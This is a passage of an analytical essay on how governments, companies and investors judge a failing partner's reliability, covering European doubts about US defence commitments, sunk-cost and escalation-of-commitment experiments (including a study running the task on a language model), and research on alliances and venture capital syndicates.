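These percentages measure how many people call the United States reliable, not how reliable they think it is. A figure of 39% could come from a country where everyone is unsure, or from one where people are certain but disagree. *Western Europeans Are Hedging on a Post-U.S. NATO* (Robinson, 2025) reports a survey that came closer to asking for a forecast. Fewer than one in ten people in Britain, Germany and France were certain that the United States would defend them, and fewer than half thought it probably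 would. So the public has clearly learned something, but nobody can say whether it has updated too little or too much without knowing the true chance of American help.

Americans have doubts about their European allies too. Smeltz reports that the share of Americans who expect these allies to help defend the United States fell from 62% to 47% in a year.

Much less is known about what officials believe, because nobody polls them and they have reasons to choose their words carefully. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, said he wanted to "achieve independence from the United States" step by step. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports that at the height of the Greenland dispute the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of a need for "a new form of European independence". But Infostart's *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett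 Orbán Anita* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the United States by far the most important ally. Part of his job is to convince Russia that the alliance would hold, so he would probably say this whatever he believed.

In October Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told reporters that the United States was in Europe "because it benefits the US". Someone who thinks this will expect American help where American interests are at stake, and a restatement of Article 5 will not reassure them much.

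Officials' expectations have been wrong in both directions, unlike Tim Clark's forecasts for the Boeing 777X, which all erred the same way. According to Apps, the Baltic states and Poland, the first members to reach the 5% spending target, had believed that doing so would secure lasting American military support. American troops then left Estonia. The leaders who feared losing 25,000 troops now look too pessimistic, although Trump has not made his final decision. Two cases are far too few to show that Europe's governments forecast well, but they count against the idea that these governments are always too trusting.

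### Spending, weapons and nuclear planning

Only some of the many steps European governments have taken since 2025 show doubt about the United States. Scazzieri's *Hedging Against Uncertainty*, written for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, describes two strategies that governments are pursuing at once. They are addressing American complaints about who pays for Europe's defence, to keep the United States involved, and they are trying to rely on it less.

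Defence spending is a poor measure of how much European governments trust the United States. The European Union has relaxed its limits on national deficits and offered its members €150 billion in low-interest loans for defence. But a government that trusted the United States completely might still spend more, because Russia had become more dangerous or because Trump demanded it.

Nuclear planning is better evidence of doubt, since a government confident of American nuclear protection has less need for another country's. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to cooperate more closely on nuclear matters, and President Macron ordered talks with partners about the future role of France's nuclear weapons. Poland and Germany have shown interest in working with France. These are still discussions, which cost far less than building new forces.

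Arms purchases seem to point the other way. Scazzieri reports that the American share of EU arms imports has steadied at about 50%. His data count weapons when they are delivered and end in 2024, so they mostly reflect orders from before Trump's return. But after his return, Belgium planned to buy American F-35 fighters, and the Netherlands, Italy and Poland were buying missiles. In a trade deal in the summer of 2025, the Europeans also promised to buy more American equipment.

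European governments have sensible reasons to keep buying American weapons. Some are better than the alternatives, countries that already fly the F-35 can't afford to switch, and many governments hope the orders will strengthen their ties with Washington. These orders may make American help more likely, but they also make a broken promise more damaging, because the buyer will need American parts and software when the promise is broken.

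At Ankara, governments announced a nine-nation defence bank and a $50 billion consortium to build long-range missiles, but such projects will take years. Until then, Europe depends on American intelligence, command systems, transport aircraft and nuclear weapons. Scazzieri estimates that Europeans need most of a decade to take over responsibility for conventional deterrence.

### Are Europe's leaders deceiving themselves?

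Rym Momtaz, who edits Carnegie Europe's blog, argues in *Europe’s Summer of Trump Delusion* (2025) that many European leaders willed themselves to believe, against much evidence, that Trump was not harming their interests, at least in the first months of his second term. They treated ordinary courtesy from him as a diplomatic breakthrough, and put too much effort into changing his mind and too little into their own security. For example, Britain and France formed a coalition to protect Ukraine after a ceasefire, but many countries would not act without the United States, and the others would not send troops while the fighting continued.

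Momtaz's evidence consists largely of public statements and diplomatic conduct. A leader who had no illusions about Trump but needed his help for another ten years might flatter him in the same way. Momtaz notes that the officials call this flattery pragmatism.

Their approach has also had some success. Scazzieri credits a small group of governments with steering Trump towards more support for Ukraine. Friedman and Graefrath (2026), who want American forces to go home, complain in *Stop bargaining with Europe, start leaving* that Europe outmanoeuvred Trump. They found in May 2026 that, despite his harsh words, the American military posture in Europe had mostly not changed. If flattery and spending helped to keep the troops there, the leaders understood Trump better than Momtaz allows, but that wouldn't show that they have understood whether those troops would fight.

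Momtaz is more convincing about military action. If the United States is unreliable, the coalition's reluctance to act without it is a serious problem, whether that reluctance comes from a mistaken belief or a lack of the necessary forces.

### One president, or the United States?

Stephen Wertheim, a historian of American foreign policy, thinks the American commitment to defend Europe has been weakening since the end of the Cold War, and that Europeans mistakenly see Trump as the cause. During the Cold War, the United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in Europe because it feared the Soviet Union could overrun the continent. In the 1990s, with that threat gone, American leaders promised to defend new NATO members because they did not expect to have to do it.

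The US Senate's debates support him. In 1998 the Senate approved the first three new members by 80 votes to 19, with little discussion of what would happen if Russia became hostile. In 2003 it approved seven more, including the three Baltic states on Russia's border, by 96 votes to 0. Only one senator mentioned Russia in the floor debate, to praise the state of relations with it.

If Wertheim is right, Europe's main error was trusting the American promise too much to begin with, long before Trump, and it will make another mistake if it restores that trust when he leaves. He wants Europe to "America-proof, not Trump-proof" its security. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, similarly notes that Trump's coalition includes advocates of a smaller American role abroad, most prominently Vice President JD Vance.

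The prevailing view among Europeans in ECFR's poll was that relations with the United States would probably improve after Trump's presidency. This view had barely changed over a year in which trust in the United States kept falling. People seem to be updating their view of Trump but not their expectations of the country after him. That would be reasonable if the problem really is one president, but a mistake on Wertheim's account.

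Congress's limit on troop cuts and the small size of the cut that allies now expect are both some evidence against Wertheim. The limit shows that American support for keeping troops in Europe extends beyond the White House. But Wertheim is mainly concerned with whether Americans would fight a major war, and neither fact is strong evidence about that.

The Atlantic Council's *Europe should take the long bet on the US* (2026) urged leaders to use the Ankara summit to reinforce the alliance's long-term foundations. A government that follows this advice knowingly accepts some risk today because it expects the partnership to recover.

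The disagreement matters most for protection that takes a decade to build, because its value depends on American reliability in the 2030s. Suppose reliability is 0.4 under Trump, and will return to 0.8 if the problem ends with his presidency but stay at 0.4 if it doesn't. The hedge in the earlier example was worth buying when reliability was below about 0.58. On those figures, a government should start building unless it thinks the chance of recovery is above 46%.

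The long bet looks worse if reliable and unreliable presidents take turns. Average reliability would then be 0.6, just high enough to make the hedge seem unnecessary. But Russia could wait for an unreliable president before attacking, so 0.4 would be the right figure for planning. Europe would need several reliable presidents in a row, or enough strength of its own to get through the terms of unreliable ones.

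### What leaving would cost

Dependence explains why Europeans stay in the alliance even if they are neither deceived nor optimistic about the United States. Smeltz cites a YouGov survey in which 75% of Germans and Poles, 66% of Italians and Spaniards and 59% of the French said that European peace and defence relied on good relations with Washington. In ECFR's poll, only 29% favoured replacing NATO with a purely European organisation.

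The threshold for leaving, introduced with the Emirates example, shows how strong this explanation is. As before, the benefit of a kept promise is 10 and the loss from a broken one is 20. If Europe left now, it would face Russia without American command systems or nuclear protection, which is not much better than having the United States fail it in a war. If that alternative is worth −15 and the exit cost is 5, the threshold is (20 − 15 − 5)/30 = 0, so Europe should stay however unreliable it thinks the United States is.

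After ten years of rearmament, the loss from a broken promise might be 8, the alternative might be worth 2 and the exit cost might be 2. The threshold for staying would then rise to 0.44, so a Europe that put American reliability at 0.4 should leave. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why European governments could think the United States very unreliable in 2026 and still restate their promises to it at Ankara.

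The allies' response to an American withdrawal also depends on its speed. RAND's *How the United States Retrenches Matters* (2026) assessed how France, Germany, Poland and Britain would probably respond to different forms of withdrawal, assuming that the United States stayed in the treaty. If American forces left gradually and in coordination with allies, RAND expects all four to try to preserve their remaining ties, because they see the United States as irreplaceable. If many troops left quickly and without coordination, the allies might conclude that Washington was indifferent to their security. Britain, Germany and Poland would then probably move faster towards European or domestically made weapons.

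American policy towards Russia could do more damage than troop cuts alone. RAND expects that if Washington and Moscow reached an agreement that neglected European security, all four would put their European ties first. They might also share less intelligence with the United States, for fear that it would reach Russia. But RAND does not expect any of them to align with Russia or China, whatever the United States does.

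Poland and Britain, and to a lesser extent Germany, might make concessions to keep Washington's favour, such as buying American arms, but France would be less willing. Poland is the most likely of the four to raise defence spending further and might consider nuclear weapons of its own, while France and Britain would struggle to find the money.

These are researchers' judgments about events that have not happened, but there is a partial precedent. An earlier RAND study, summarised in a RAND newsletter, examined how West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan responded to limited American withdrawals in the 1960s and 1970s. These allies tended to spend more on defence, work more closely with their neighbours and stay aligned with the United States. South Korea also started a nuclear programme, which it later abandoned. Europe is now hedging while staying allied in much the same way, but none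 of the earlier cases involved an American demand for an ally's territory.

RAND's forecast also suggests that dependence is only part of the explanation. RAND expects a sudden American withdrawal to change where the four allies buy weapons. If they had already lost all trust in American protection, they would learn little from a withdrawal, so some trust presumably remains. Under-updating could therefore distort their arms orders, among other decisions. A fighter ordered today will fly for decades, and no treaty obliges a government to order an American one.

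Brookings' *How can a Europeanized NATO defend Europe with reduced American support* describes NATO's command structure as the alliance's brain, and warns that Europeans would be "brainless" without the United States for the foreseeable future. Yet there is little discussion of which country could take over command. Deciding that would cost very little compared with buying aircraft or missiles, so a shortage of money can't explain the delay. Fear might explain it. Scazzieri thinks many Europeans may remain paralysed by the worry that becoming more self-reliant will make the Americans leave sooner. Governments could avoid that risk by planning in secret, and if they are doing so, outsiders will wrongly take the lack of visible planning as a sign that they trust the United States.

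## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment in experiments

Money already spent on a partnership, unlike Europe's dependence on American forces, is not a reason to stay in it, though people often treat it as one.

Suppose a company has spent 80 on a project that will return 30 once finished. If finishing costs another 20, the company should finish, because it would lose 70 overall instead of 80. If finishing costs another 40, it should stop, because finishing would increase its loss from 80 to 90. The 80 already spent has no bearing on either decision.

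Experimenters can vary a project's history while keeping its remaining cost and future return the same, though they haven't always managed to do so.

### Responsibility for the first decision

In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling income. They gave $10 million to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, then learned how both had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Some students heard that the division they had picked had recovered, and others that it had kept losing money. In another version, a different executive had made the first decision and the students made only the second.

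In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then failed. In every version of the experiment, the company had already invested $10 million, so Staw varied personal responsibility and not the amount of sunk cost.

A student might have two legitimate reasons to give that division more money. Someone who had picked it presumably thought it was the better one, and could reasonably keep some of that opinion after bad news. A failing division might also need the money more. But neither reason explains Staw's finding that responsibility and bad news together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

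Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants gave more to whichever product had done better, and it made no difference who had made the first decision. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, which gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups as small as 0.26 standard deviations. With no money at stake, participants might have paid little attention and split the $20 million evenly, but only 11% split it that way.

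Białek and colleagues left out Staw's request that the students who made the first decision briefly justify it in writing. They argue that his hypothesis did not include written justification and that writing may simply help people remember the case. However, defending a choice on paper may be part of what makes someone feel responsible for it, so the omission could have weakened the treatment.

Other attempts have also had mixed results. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) used the version in which the executive is responsible and the news is bad, and found no escalation. Some types of people cut the failing division's funds, and others gave the two divisions similar amounts. Białek and colleagues cite one study that found escalation among Germans but not among Chinese participants. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists Białek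 and colleagues' own study as a failed replication and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. Responsibility may well make people escalate under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones.

This weakens one way of detecting the effect of sunk costs in a real partnership, which is to see what a new leader does. If responsibility matters little, she may feel as bound by her predecessor's spending as he did. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Olivola in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A new leader's decision to end a partnership is still informative, but one who continues it may be honouring an inherited sunk cost.

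### Money already spent

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied whether money had already been spent. They asked students to imagine running a company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. They asked 60 other students whether to spend $1 million on starting such a project, with the rival's plane already on sale, and only 10 were in favour.

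These students might have assumed that a $1 million plane would be bad, so Arkes and Blumer raised the cost of the new project to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 were in favour. But in neither version could students get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, as the first group could. The first group's choice resembles the example in which 80 is spent, 20 remains and finishing is right. The better rival makes it doubtful that the plane would sell at all, but students in a follow-up gave the nearly finished plane a 41% chance of financial success. On that estimate, spending $1 million makes sense if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million.

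Students who considered the new $1 million project put its chance of success at 34%. Past spending therefore seems to have made people more optimistic as well as more willing to continue, which makes sunk cost harder to separate from under-updating. But the difference in optimism is too small to explain the decisions. If estimates followed a bell curve and everyone used the same cut-off, a rise of that size would have increased the share in favour from 17% to about 26%, but the actual share was 85%. For a partner whose reliability should be put at 0.40, an equivalent distortion would raise the estimate to about 0.47, still well below the 0.67 needed to justify staying in the earlier example with free exit.

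Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money, selling season tickets for the Ohio University theatre at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those who had received a discount of $2 or $7 used 3.32 and 3.29. The larger discount should have reduced attendance more than the smaller one, but the two discount groups attended almost equally. The three groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, and price had no significant effect over the season as a whole.

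Arkes and Blumer's best-known question has a different problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, but 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. But when another group imagined winning a free trip to either place, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100, although they had spent nothing. Perhaps students in both groups chose the more expensive trip because it sounded better.

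Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled effect sizes from many experiments of this kind (98 according to their abstract, 100 according to their results table). On average, sunk costs increased people's tendency to stick with an option by 0.50 standard deviations, which means that the average person with a sunk cost is more inclined to persist than about 69% of people without one.

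| Decision | Effect sizes | Average, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep using something already paid for | 38 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| Whether to keep funding something unfinished | 62 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 |

The difference between the two kinds of decision could be due to chance, but time affected them in opposite ways. When people had already paid for something, such as a ticket, the sunk-cost effect weakened as time passed. When a project needed more money, the effect was larger after a long delay. Roth and colleagues suggest that people may treat the elapsed time itself as an investment. Most partnerships need further spending, so if this result holds outside the laboratory, old partnerships should be more affected than new ones.

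Studies vary widely around this average. In a computer game about hunting for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Białek and colleagues cite another study whose participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in a behavioural task. For funding decisions, however, Roth and colleagues found a larger effect outside hypothetical stories than in them, which is evidence against the effect being an artefact of such stories.

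Leaving failed studies unpublished could also have inflated the average. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 missing studies with null results to bring it down to 0.2. This makes missing studies less of a concern, but the calculation doesn't account for flaws in the published ones, such as those in the ski-trip question.

### Why people persist

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) observed in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that researchers had proposed many causes of escalation over more than 35 years but had made little effort to compare them systematically. Four of the main proposed causes lead to different predictions.

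According to the self-justification account, people keep investing because stopping would mean admitting that they chose badly. Arkes and Blumer propose a similar explanation, that people hate to appear wasteful. In one of their questions, students imagined that they had cooked two identical dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. Another question asked students whether they would buy a bankrupt competitor's printing press at a bargain price. Of those told that they had just bought delivery trucks, 49 of 64 said yes. Only 43 of 81 said yes when told that they had just bought a new press, which would look like a waste if they bought the bargain one too.

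Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. The project with 80 spent and 40 still to spend could have a one-in-four chance of returning 120 and otherwise return nothing, which gives the same average return of 30. Finishing is still a bad bet, because 30 is less than the remaining 40. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the pain of stopping is 8.9 (the square root of 80). Continuing leads to either no loss or a loss of 120, and the average pain is 8.2, so the person continues.

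Someone who had spent nothing would see the same bet as a one-in-four chance of gaining 80 and a three-in-four chance of losing 40, and would refuse it. If the return were a certain 30, even the person who had lost 80 would stop, because losing 90 is worse than losing 80. Loss framing therefore predicts that people will persist when they have a chance of recovering much of what they lost, but not when the failure is certain.

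People may also keep spending on a project because they want to finish it. Roth and colleagues cite a study by Garland in which willingness to spend more rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But a project that has used most of its budget is usually nearly finished, and several researchers think earlier studies mistook a desire to complete the project for an effect of sunk costs. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep past spending constant while changing how much work is left.

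The remaining explanation is concern for reputation. A manager who abandons her own project shows her employer that she chose badly, which damages her career. The company doesn't bear that damage, so continuing may be good for her but bad for the company.

| Explanation | Persistence should be strongest | If someone else made the first decision | If nobody will find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | after bad news about one's own choice | weaker | unchanged |
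| Loss framing | when a gamble might recover the loss | unchanged if the newcomer also counts the loss | unchanged |
| Nearness to completion | when little work remains | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reputation | when others will judge a reversal | weaker | gone |

The failed replication counts against self-justification. It is weaker evidence against reputation, because people filling in a survey had little reputation to protect. Arkes and Blumer also told the plane story about another company, so that the students had no role in it. Of 58 students asked whether the company should finish its plane, 37 said yes, compared with only 2 of the 37 asked whether it should start one. Support for finishing was higher when students imagined running the company themselves (85% against 64%), so personal involvement may matter, but most of the effect remained without it.

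### When past spending is worth considering

Some economists think the sunk cost fallacy is less common than it looks. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people in many situations can rationally take past spending into account, because it carries information, affects reputations, or changes how much money and time they have left.

An army that has exercised with an ally for ten years knows how the ally's officers plan and which of the ally's radios work. That knowledge is valuable in the next operation, and the money spent on exercises is a rough measure of it. A government that abandons partners at the first setback may also find it harder to attract new ones, just as states with a good record seem to gain allies more easily. A company that has spent 80 of its budget of 100 on a project can finish it for 20, but can't start a better one that costs 50.

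All of these are future effects, so they belong in the formula for staying, as part of the value of the partnership or of the alternatives. An outsider who leaves them out will see a sunk-cost fallacy where there isn't one. But anyone who can't say what the past spending has made possible has little basis for citing them.

Past spending may also be useful to people with imperfect memories. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost bias stems from limited memory, and reports an experiment that gives the theory some support. Someone who has forgotten why she backed an expensive project might reasonably infer from the expense that she had good reasons. This could easily happen in a ministry where officials change posts every few years. The inference becomes dangerous when those reasons no longer hold, for instance because the partner has since broken its promises.

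The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of the sunk cost fallacy mostly involve organisations and probably have non-psychological causes, such as competition. If so, experiments on individuals may have little to do with why organisations persist.

### Training, experience and groups

Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy seems to offer little protection against it. Arkes and Blumer asked the ski-trip question of economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 20 of 61 chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as among psychology students. That question may measure something other than sunk costs, but Roth and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economic decisions across the studies they pooled. Białek and colleagues found that neither numerical ability nor a habit of careful reflection predicted escalation,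 though they observed little escalation.

Sunk costs affected older people less in decisions about using things they had paid for. In decisions about further funding, the effect was somewhat larger in student samples than in others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. They advise against using undergraduates to draw conclusions about companies.

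Groups might be better or worse than individuals at abandoning a failing plan. An extra member may notice that the plan has failed, but may also be committed to it after voting for it. Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, extended the loss-framing explanation to groups and tested it with six investment scenarios. In each, further spending would probably deepen the loss but might reverse it. On this account, a committee whose members see stopping as accepting a sure loss can escalate even if none of them made the original decision.

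### Language models given the same task

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's task for OpenAI's language model o4-mini and ran 500 trials in each condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first decision | Division failed | Division recovered |
|---|---|---|
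| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and did so slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. This is the opposite of Staw's result. The model was told in its prompt that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment, which might have encouraged it to change course.

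As an adviser to an executive, the model didn't seem to show good judgment. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it endorsed moving money out of one only 13% of the time, compared with 86% of the time for a successful division.

Most strikingly, pairs of models that discussed the decision escalated in 46% of trials when one decided and the other advised, and in 99% when they decided as equals. The 99% needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. At these rates, about 182 pairs in each arrangement would have escalated if the arrangement made no difference. The paper gives this number as 68, which is the right figure for pairs that did not escalate. Its discussion also lists the pairs among the cases of rational behaviour. The researchers may have reversed a label.

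In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, had stock options tied to it, and was paying for a divorce and a child's education. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues call this escalation, but the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division regardless of what it had already cost. The experiment also had no version without these pressures for comparison.

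*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper, but the three models it tested date from 2024 and are all older than o4-mini. It pooled sunk cost with three other errors of judgment, including letting irrelevant numbers influence estimates. Cues meant to trigger these errors shifted the models' answers by about 3 to 8 percentage points, and instructions meant to reduce bias made this group of errors worse. The pooled figures don't show how much of either effect was due to sunk costs.

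### From projects to partners

None of these tasks tests judgements about a partner's reliability. Unlike an unfinished plane, a partner makes promises and can respond to how much it is trusted. It may work harder if it fears losing a contract, or become careless if it sees that its customer will never leave. Further investment can also make a partner more reliable, as when a government trains an ally's army, so an organisation that persists may be trying to change its partner and not just gambling on it.

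Bank lending is a closer parallel to coalitions, because a borrower is a partner that has promised to repay. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would bring intervention from their own bank, and became more committed to that borrower. A risk rating is meant to forecast the borrower's conduct, so commitment seems to have distorted the lenders' recorded beliefs. Their private beliefs may have been more accurate, since keeping the old rating also kept their superiors from intervening.

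Staw's design could test whether responsibility for choosing a partner affects beliefs about its reliability or only the decision to keep it. Half the participants would choose a supplier and half would inherit one, and then both groups would see the same missed delivery. The experimenter would ask how likely the next delivery was to arrive on time, before and after the missed one, and then whether to renew the contract. If those who chose the supplier lowered their forecasts by less than the evidence required, and the others didn't, responsibility would have caused under-updating. If both groups ended with the same forecast but those who chose the supplier renewed more often, responsibility would have affected only the decision.

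## Companies, lenders and governments that stay with failing partners

Companies often leave their partners. *Survival, Short-Term and Long-Term Performance of Strategic Alliances* (Lunnan and Haugland, 2002) cites Park and Ungson's (1997) finding that about half of the joint ventures they studied had dissolved. It also cites reports that as many as 70% of alliances between companies are unsuccessful.

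Suppose both figures held for the same 100 alliances, so that 70 were failures and 50 had ended. If only failing alliances ended, 20 failures would still be running. But companies also end alliances that have done their job. If 15 of the 50 had succeeded, 35 failing alliances would still be running, half of all the failures. So companies may keep many failing partners even though they end about half of their partnerships.

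### Business alliances that outlast their purpose

Inkpen and Ross (2001), in *Why Do Some Strategic Alliances Persist beyond Their Useful Life?*, examined alliances that had continued for years without achieving what the partners wanted, and asked why the companies had persisted. Cases chosen because they lasted can't show how common such persistence is. They also can't show which causes matter most, unless someone checks whether the same causes were missing from failing alliances that companies ended.

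Klossek, Meyer and Nippa (2015), in *Why Do Strategic Alliances Persist?*, offer a theoretical model in which managers overvalue the net benefits of an alliance because of biases that can arise in an individual manager, between colleagues, within the company or between the partner companies. They did not test the model on data, but it suggests how a manager could judge her partner's reliability correctly and still stay when she should leave, an error that her forecast of reliability would not reveal. In the earlier example with free exit, a manager who correctly puts reliability at 0.60 after a breach should leave, because the threshold is 0.67. If she thinks a kept promise is worth 20 when it is worth 10, her threshold falls to 0.50 and she stays.

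Managers seem to consider a partner's reliability when deciding whether to stay in an alliance. Patzelt and Shepherd (2008), in *The Decision to Persist with Underperforming Alliances*, ran an experiment in which 88 alliance managers made 2,816 decisions about persisting. Their decisions depended on how much they trusted the partner's competence and goodwill, and on how much control they had over its results and behaviour. Trust and control also affected each other's influence, as one would expect if control works as a hedge. The experiment supports the view that managers' beliefs about a partner influence whether they persist, but it did not test whether their trust would have fallen far enough after a real breach.

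Lunnan and Haugland followed 100 contract-based alliances of Norwegian engineering companies for five years. They compared those that ended abruptly, before the agreed period was over, with those that survived. Alliances that gave a company access to strategically important resources were less likely to end abruptly. This fits the exit-cost explanation, because such resources are hard to replace.

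New alliances ended more often than old ones. Sunk costs could explain this, since Roth and colleagues' pooled experiments suggest that people become more attached to unfinished projects as time passes. The same pattern could also occur without any attachment, because bad alliances tend to end sooner. Suppose half of all new alliances are bad and end at a rate of 30% a year, while the good ones end at 5%. In the first year, 17.5% of the alliances will end. After five years, most of the bad ones will have gone, and the remaining alliances will end at a rate of about 9.5% a year.

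Exit can also cost one partner much more than the other. *Breaking Up is Never Easy* (Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra, 2008) describes an alliance between a carmaker and the company Sames that "ended disastrously" in 2001, when the carmaker pulled out at little cost to itself. A study that classes the whole alliance as having high or low exit costs will be wrong about one of the partners.

### Investors who keep paying

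Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and pay in stages, called rounds, so they decide several times whether to continue. The young company is a partner because the investment depends on it making the progress it promised. Venture capital firms usually invest together in groups called syndicates, whose members rely on one another to keep contributing. Much of the firms' money comes from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments.

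Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied how American venture capital firms decided whether to keep funding a company, and analysed their investments from 1989 to 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to stop, even though expected returns declined from round to round. Firms may have stopped less often because bad companies had already dropped out, but that alone should have left better companies and higher returns.

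But the decline in returns doesn't establish that the later investments were mistakes. If a dollar brings back $3 on average in the first round and $1.50 in the fourth, a firm should usually make both investments. Guler suggests that politics within the firm, and pressure from co-investors and limited partners, may lead it to keep investing regardless of the return it expects. If so, the investors' beliefs may be accurate, and they continue because stopping would cause trouble with colleagues and other investors.

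Some of the delay may come from uncertainty about whether the company is failing. In Guler's *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), differences between investors, such as their experience in the company's industry and their closeness to the company, helped explain how they handled unsuccessful companies but not successful ones. Guler infers that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress. An investor who reacts slowly to an ambiguous sign is not necessarily under-updating.

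*Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* tracked 1,060 European investments in 684 technology companies and found that domestic investors tended to escalate their commitment to failing companies more than foreign ones did. Domestic investors could presumably learn of a company's troubles more easily, which suggests that better information is not enough to make investors leave. The researchers attribute the difference to emotional, social and institutional factors, which would make past commitment or the social consequences of leaving a better explanation than ignorance. But investors close to a company may also be more able to rescue it, which would give them a sound reason to stay longer.

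The venture capitalist who writes the blog AVC says in *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015) that he was taught about sunk costs at business school but still had to learn the lesson "the hard way". Most of the investments he made to protect money already in a company turned out marginal or bad. But he adds that venture capital is a small world in which reputation matters, so an investor can't always treat each round as an isolated bet.

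### What happens to partners who leave

Zhelyazkov and Gulati (2016), in *After the Break-Up*, measured that reputational damage among American venture capital firms from 1985 to 2008. They counted a firm as having withdrawn when it permanently disappeared from a company's group of investors. Firms were less likely to invest again with a firm that had abandoned them. The higher the share of withdrawals in a firm's record, the less likely any other firm was to choose it. The abandoned investors' contacts were even less likely to choose it, apparently because they had heard about the withdrawals privately.

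The first of these effects could be resentment. The other two are better evidence of learning, because a firm that has never worked with the one that withdrew has no grievance against it. The public and private effects weakened each other, which Zhelyazkov and Gulati attribute to overlap in the information. A careful Bayesian would also avoid counting the same evidence twice. But as with states that break treaties, nobody has calculated how large the overall response should have been, and some withdrawals may not have broken any promise.

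Cabral, Kumar and Park (2024) found a similar response to corporate venture capital units, the investment arms of large companies. Start-ups and other investors tended to avoid units that had been uncommitted or capricious. A unit that kept contributing round after round, whatever was happening at its parent company, improved its chance of joining later syndicates.

So an investor may have good reason to put money into a failing company. Suppose that investing another $5 million would bring back $4 million on average, but withdrawing would cost the firm a future deal worth $1.5 million. Investing would then lose $1 million on average, which is $500,000 less than withdrawing would. HKUST's (2017) summary of Zhelyazkov and Gulati's research suggests that investors who seem to be wasting money on failing companies may be making this trade-off.

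Guler's thesis, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, gives a reason to doubt that reputational benefits explain most of the persistence. Guler found that venture capitalists differed in their ability to stop failing investments but not in how well they managed successful ones, and that those who were better at stopping performed better in the long run. If persistence usually helped firms enough through reputation to make up for its losses, the firms that were good at stopping should have had less of an advantage. General skill doesn't easily explain the result either, because skilled firms should also have managed their successful investments better. Firms with more experience and less spare money were better at stopping, which suggests that some of the others stayed because they could afford to.

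By contrast, Tavits (2008) found in *The Role of Parties' Past Behavior in Coalition Formation* that political parties were less likely to govern together again if their coalition had broken up because its members fell out or one of them withdrew. The study used data on governing coalitions in eastern and western Europe from 1950 to 2006. A party that withdrew lost credibility with its former partners, but other parties did not shun it.

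The former partners' reaction looks like learning, though a policy disagreement that lasted until the next election could also explain it. The other parties' indifference is harder to interpret. They may have given a clear breach too little weight, or they may have reasonably judged that a quarrel between two parties was better evidence about that pair than about how either would treat a third. Parties also have far fewer alternatives than investors. A party with 40 seats in a parliament of 100 may have only two possible partners, and it can sensibly govern with one it distrusts if the other is worse.

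### Loan losses after managers leave

Unlike most organisations, banks have to record how reliable they think their partners are. A bank that lends 100 and expects to lose 60 if the borrower defaults might set aside 6 if it thinks the chance of default is 10%, or 18 if it thinks the chance is 30%. This sum, called a provision, is based on a forecast of whether the borrower will repay. The bank writes off the loan later, if it accepts that it will not recover it.

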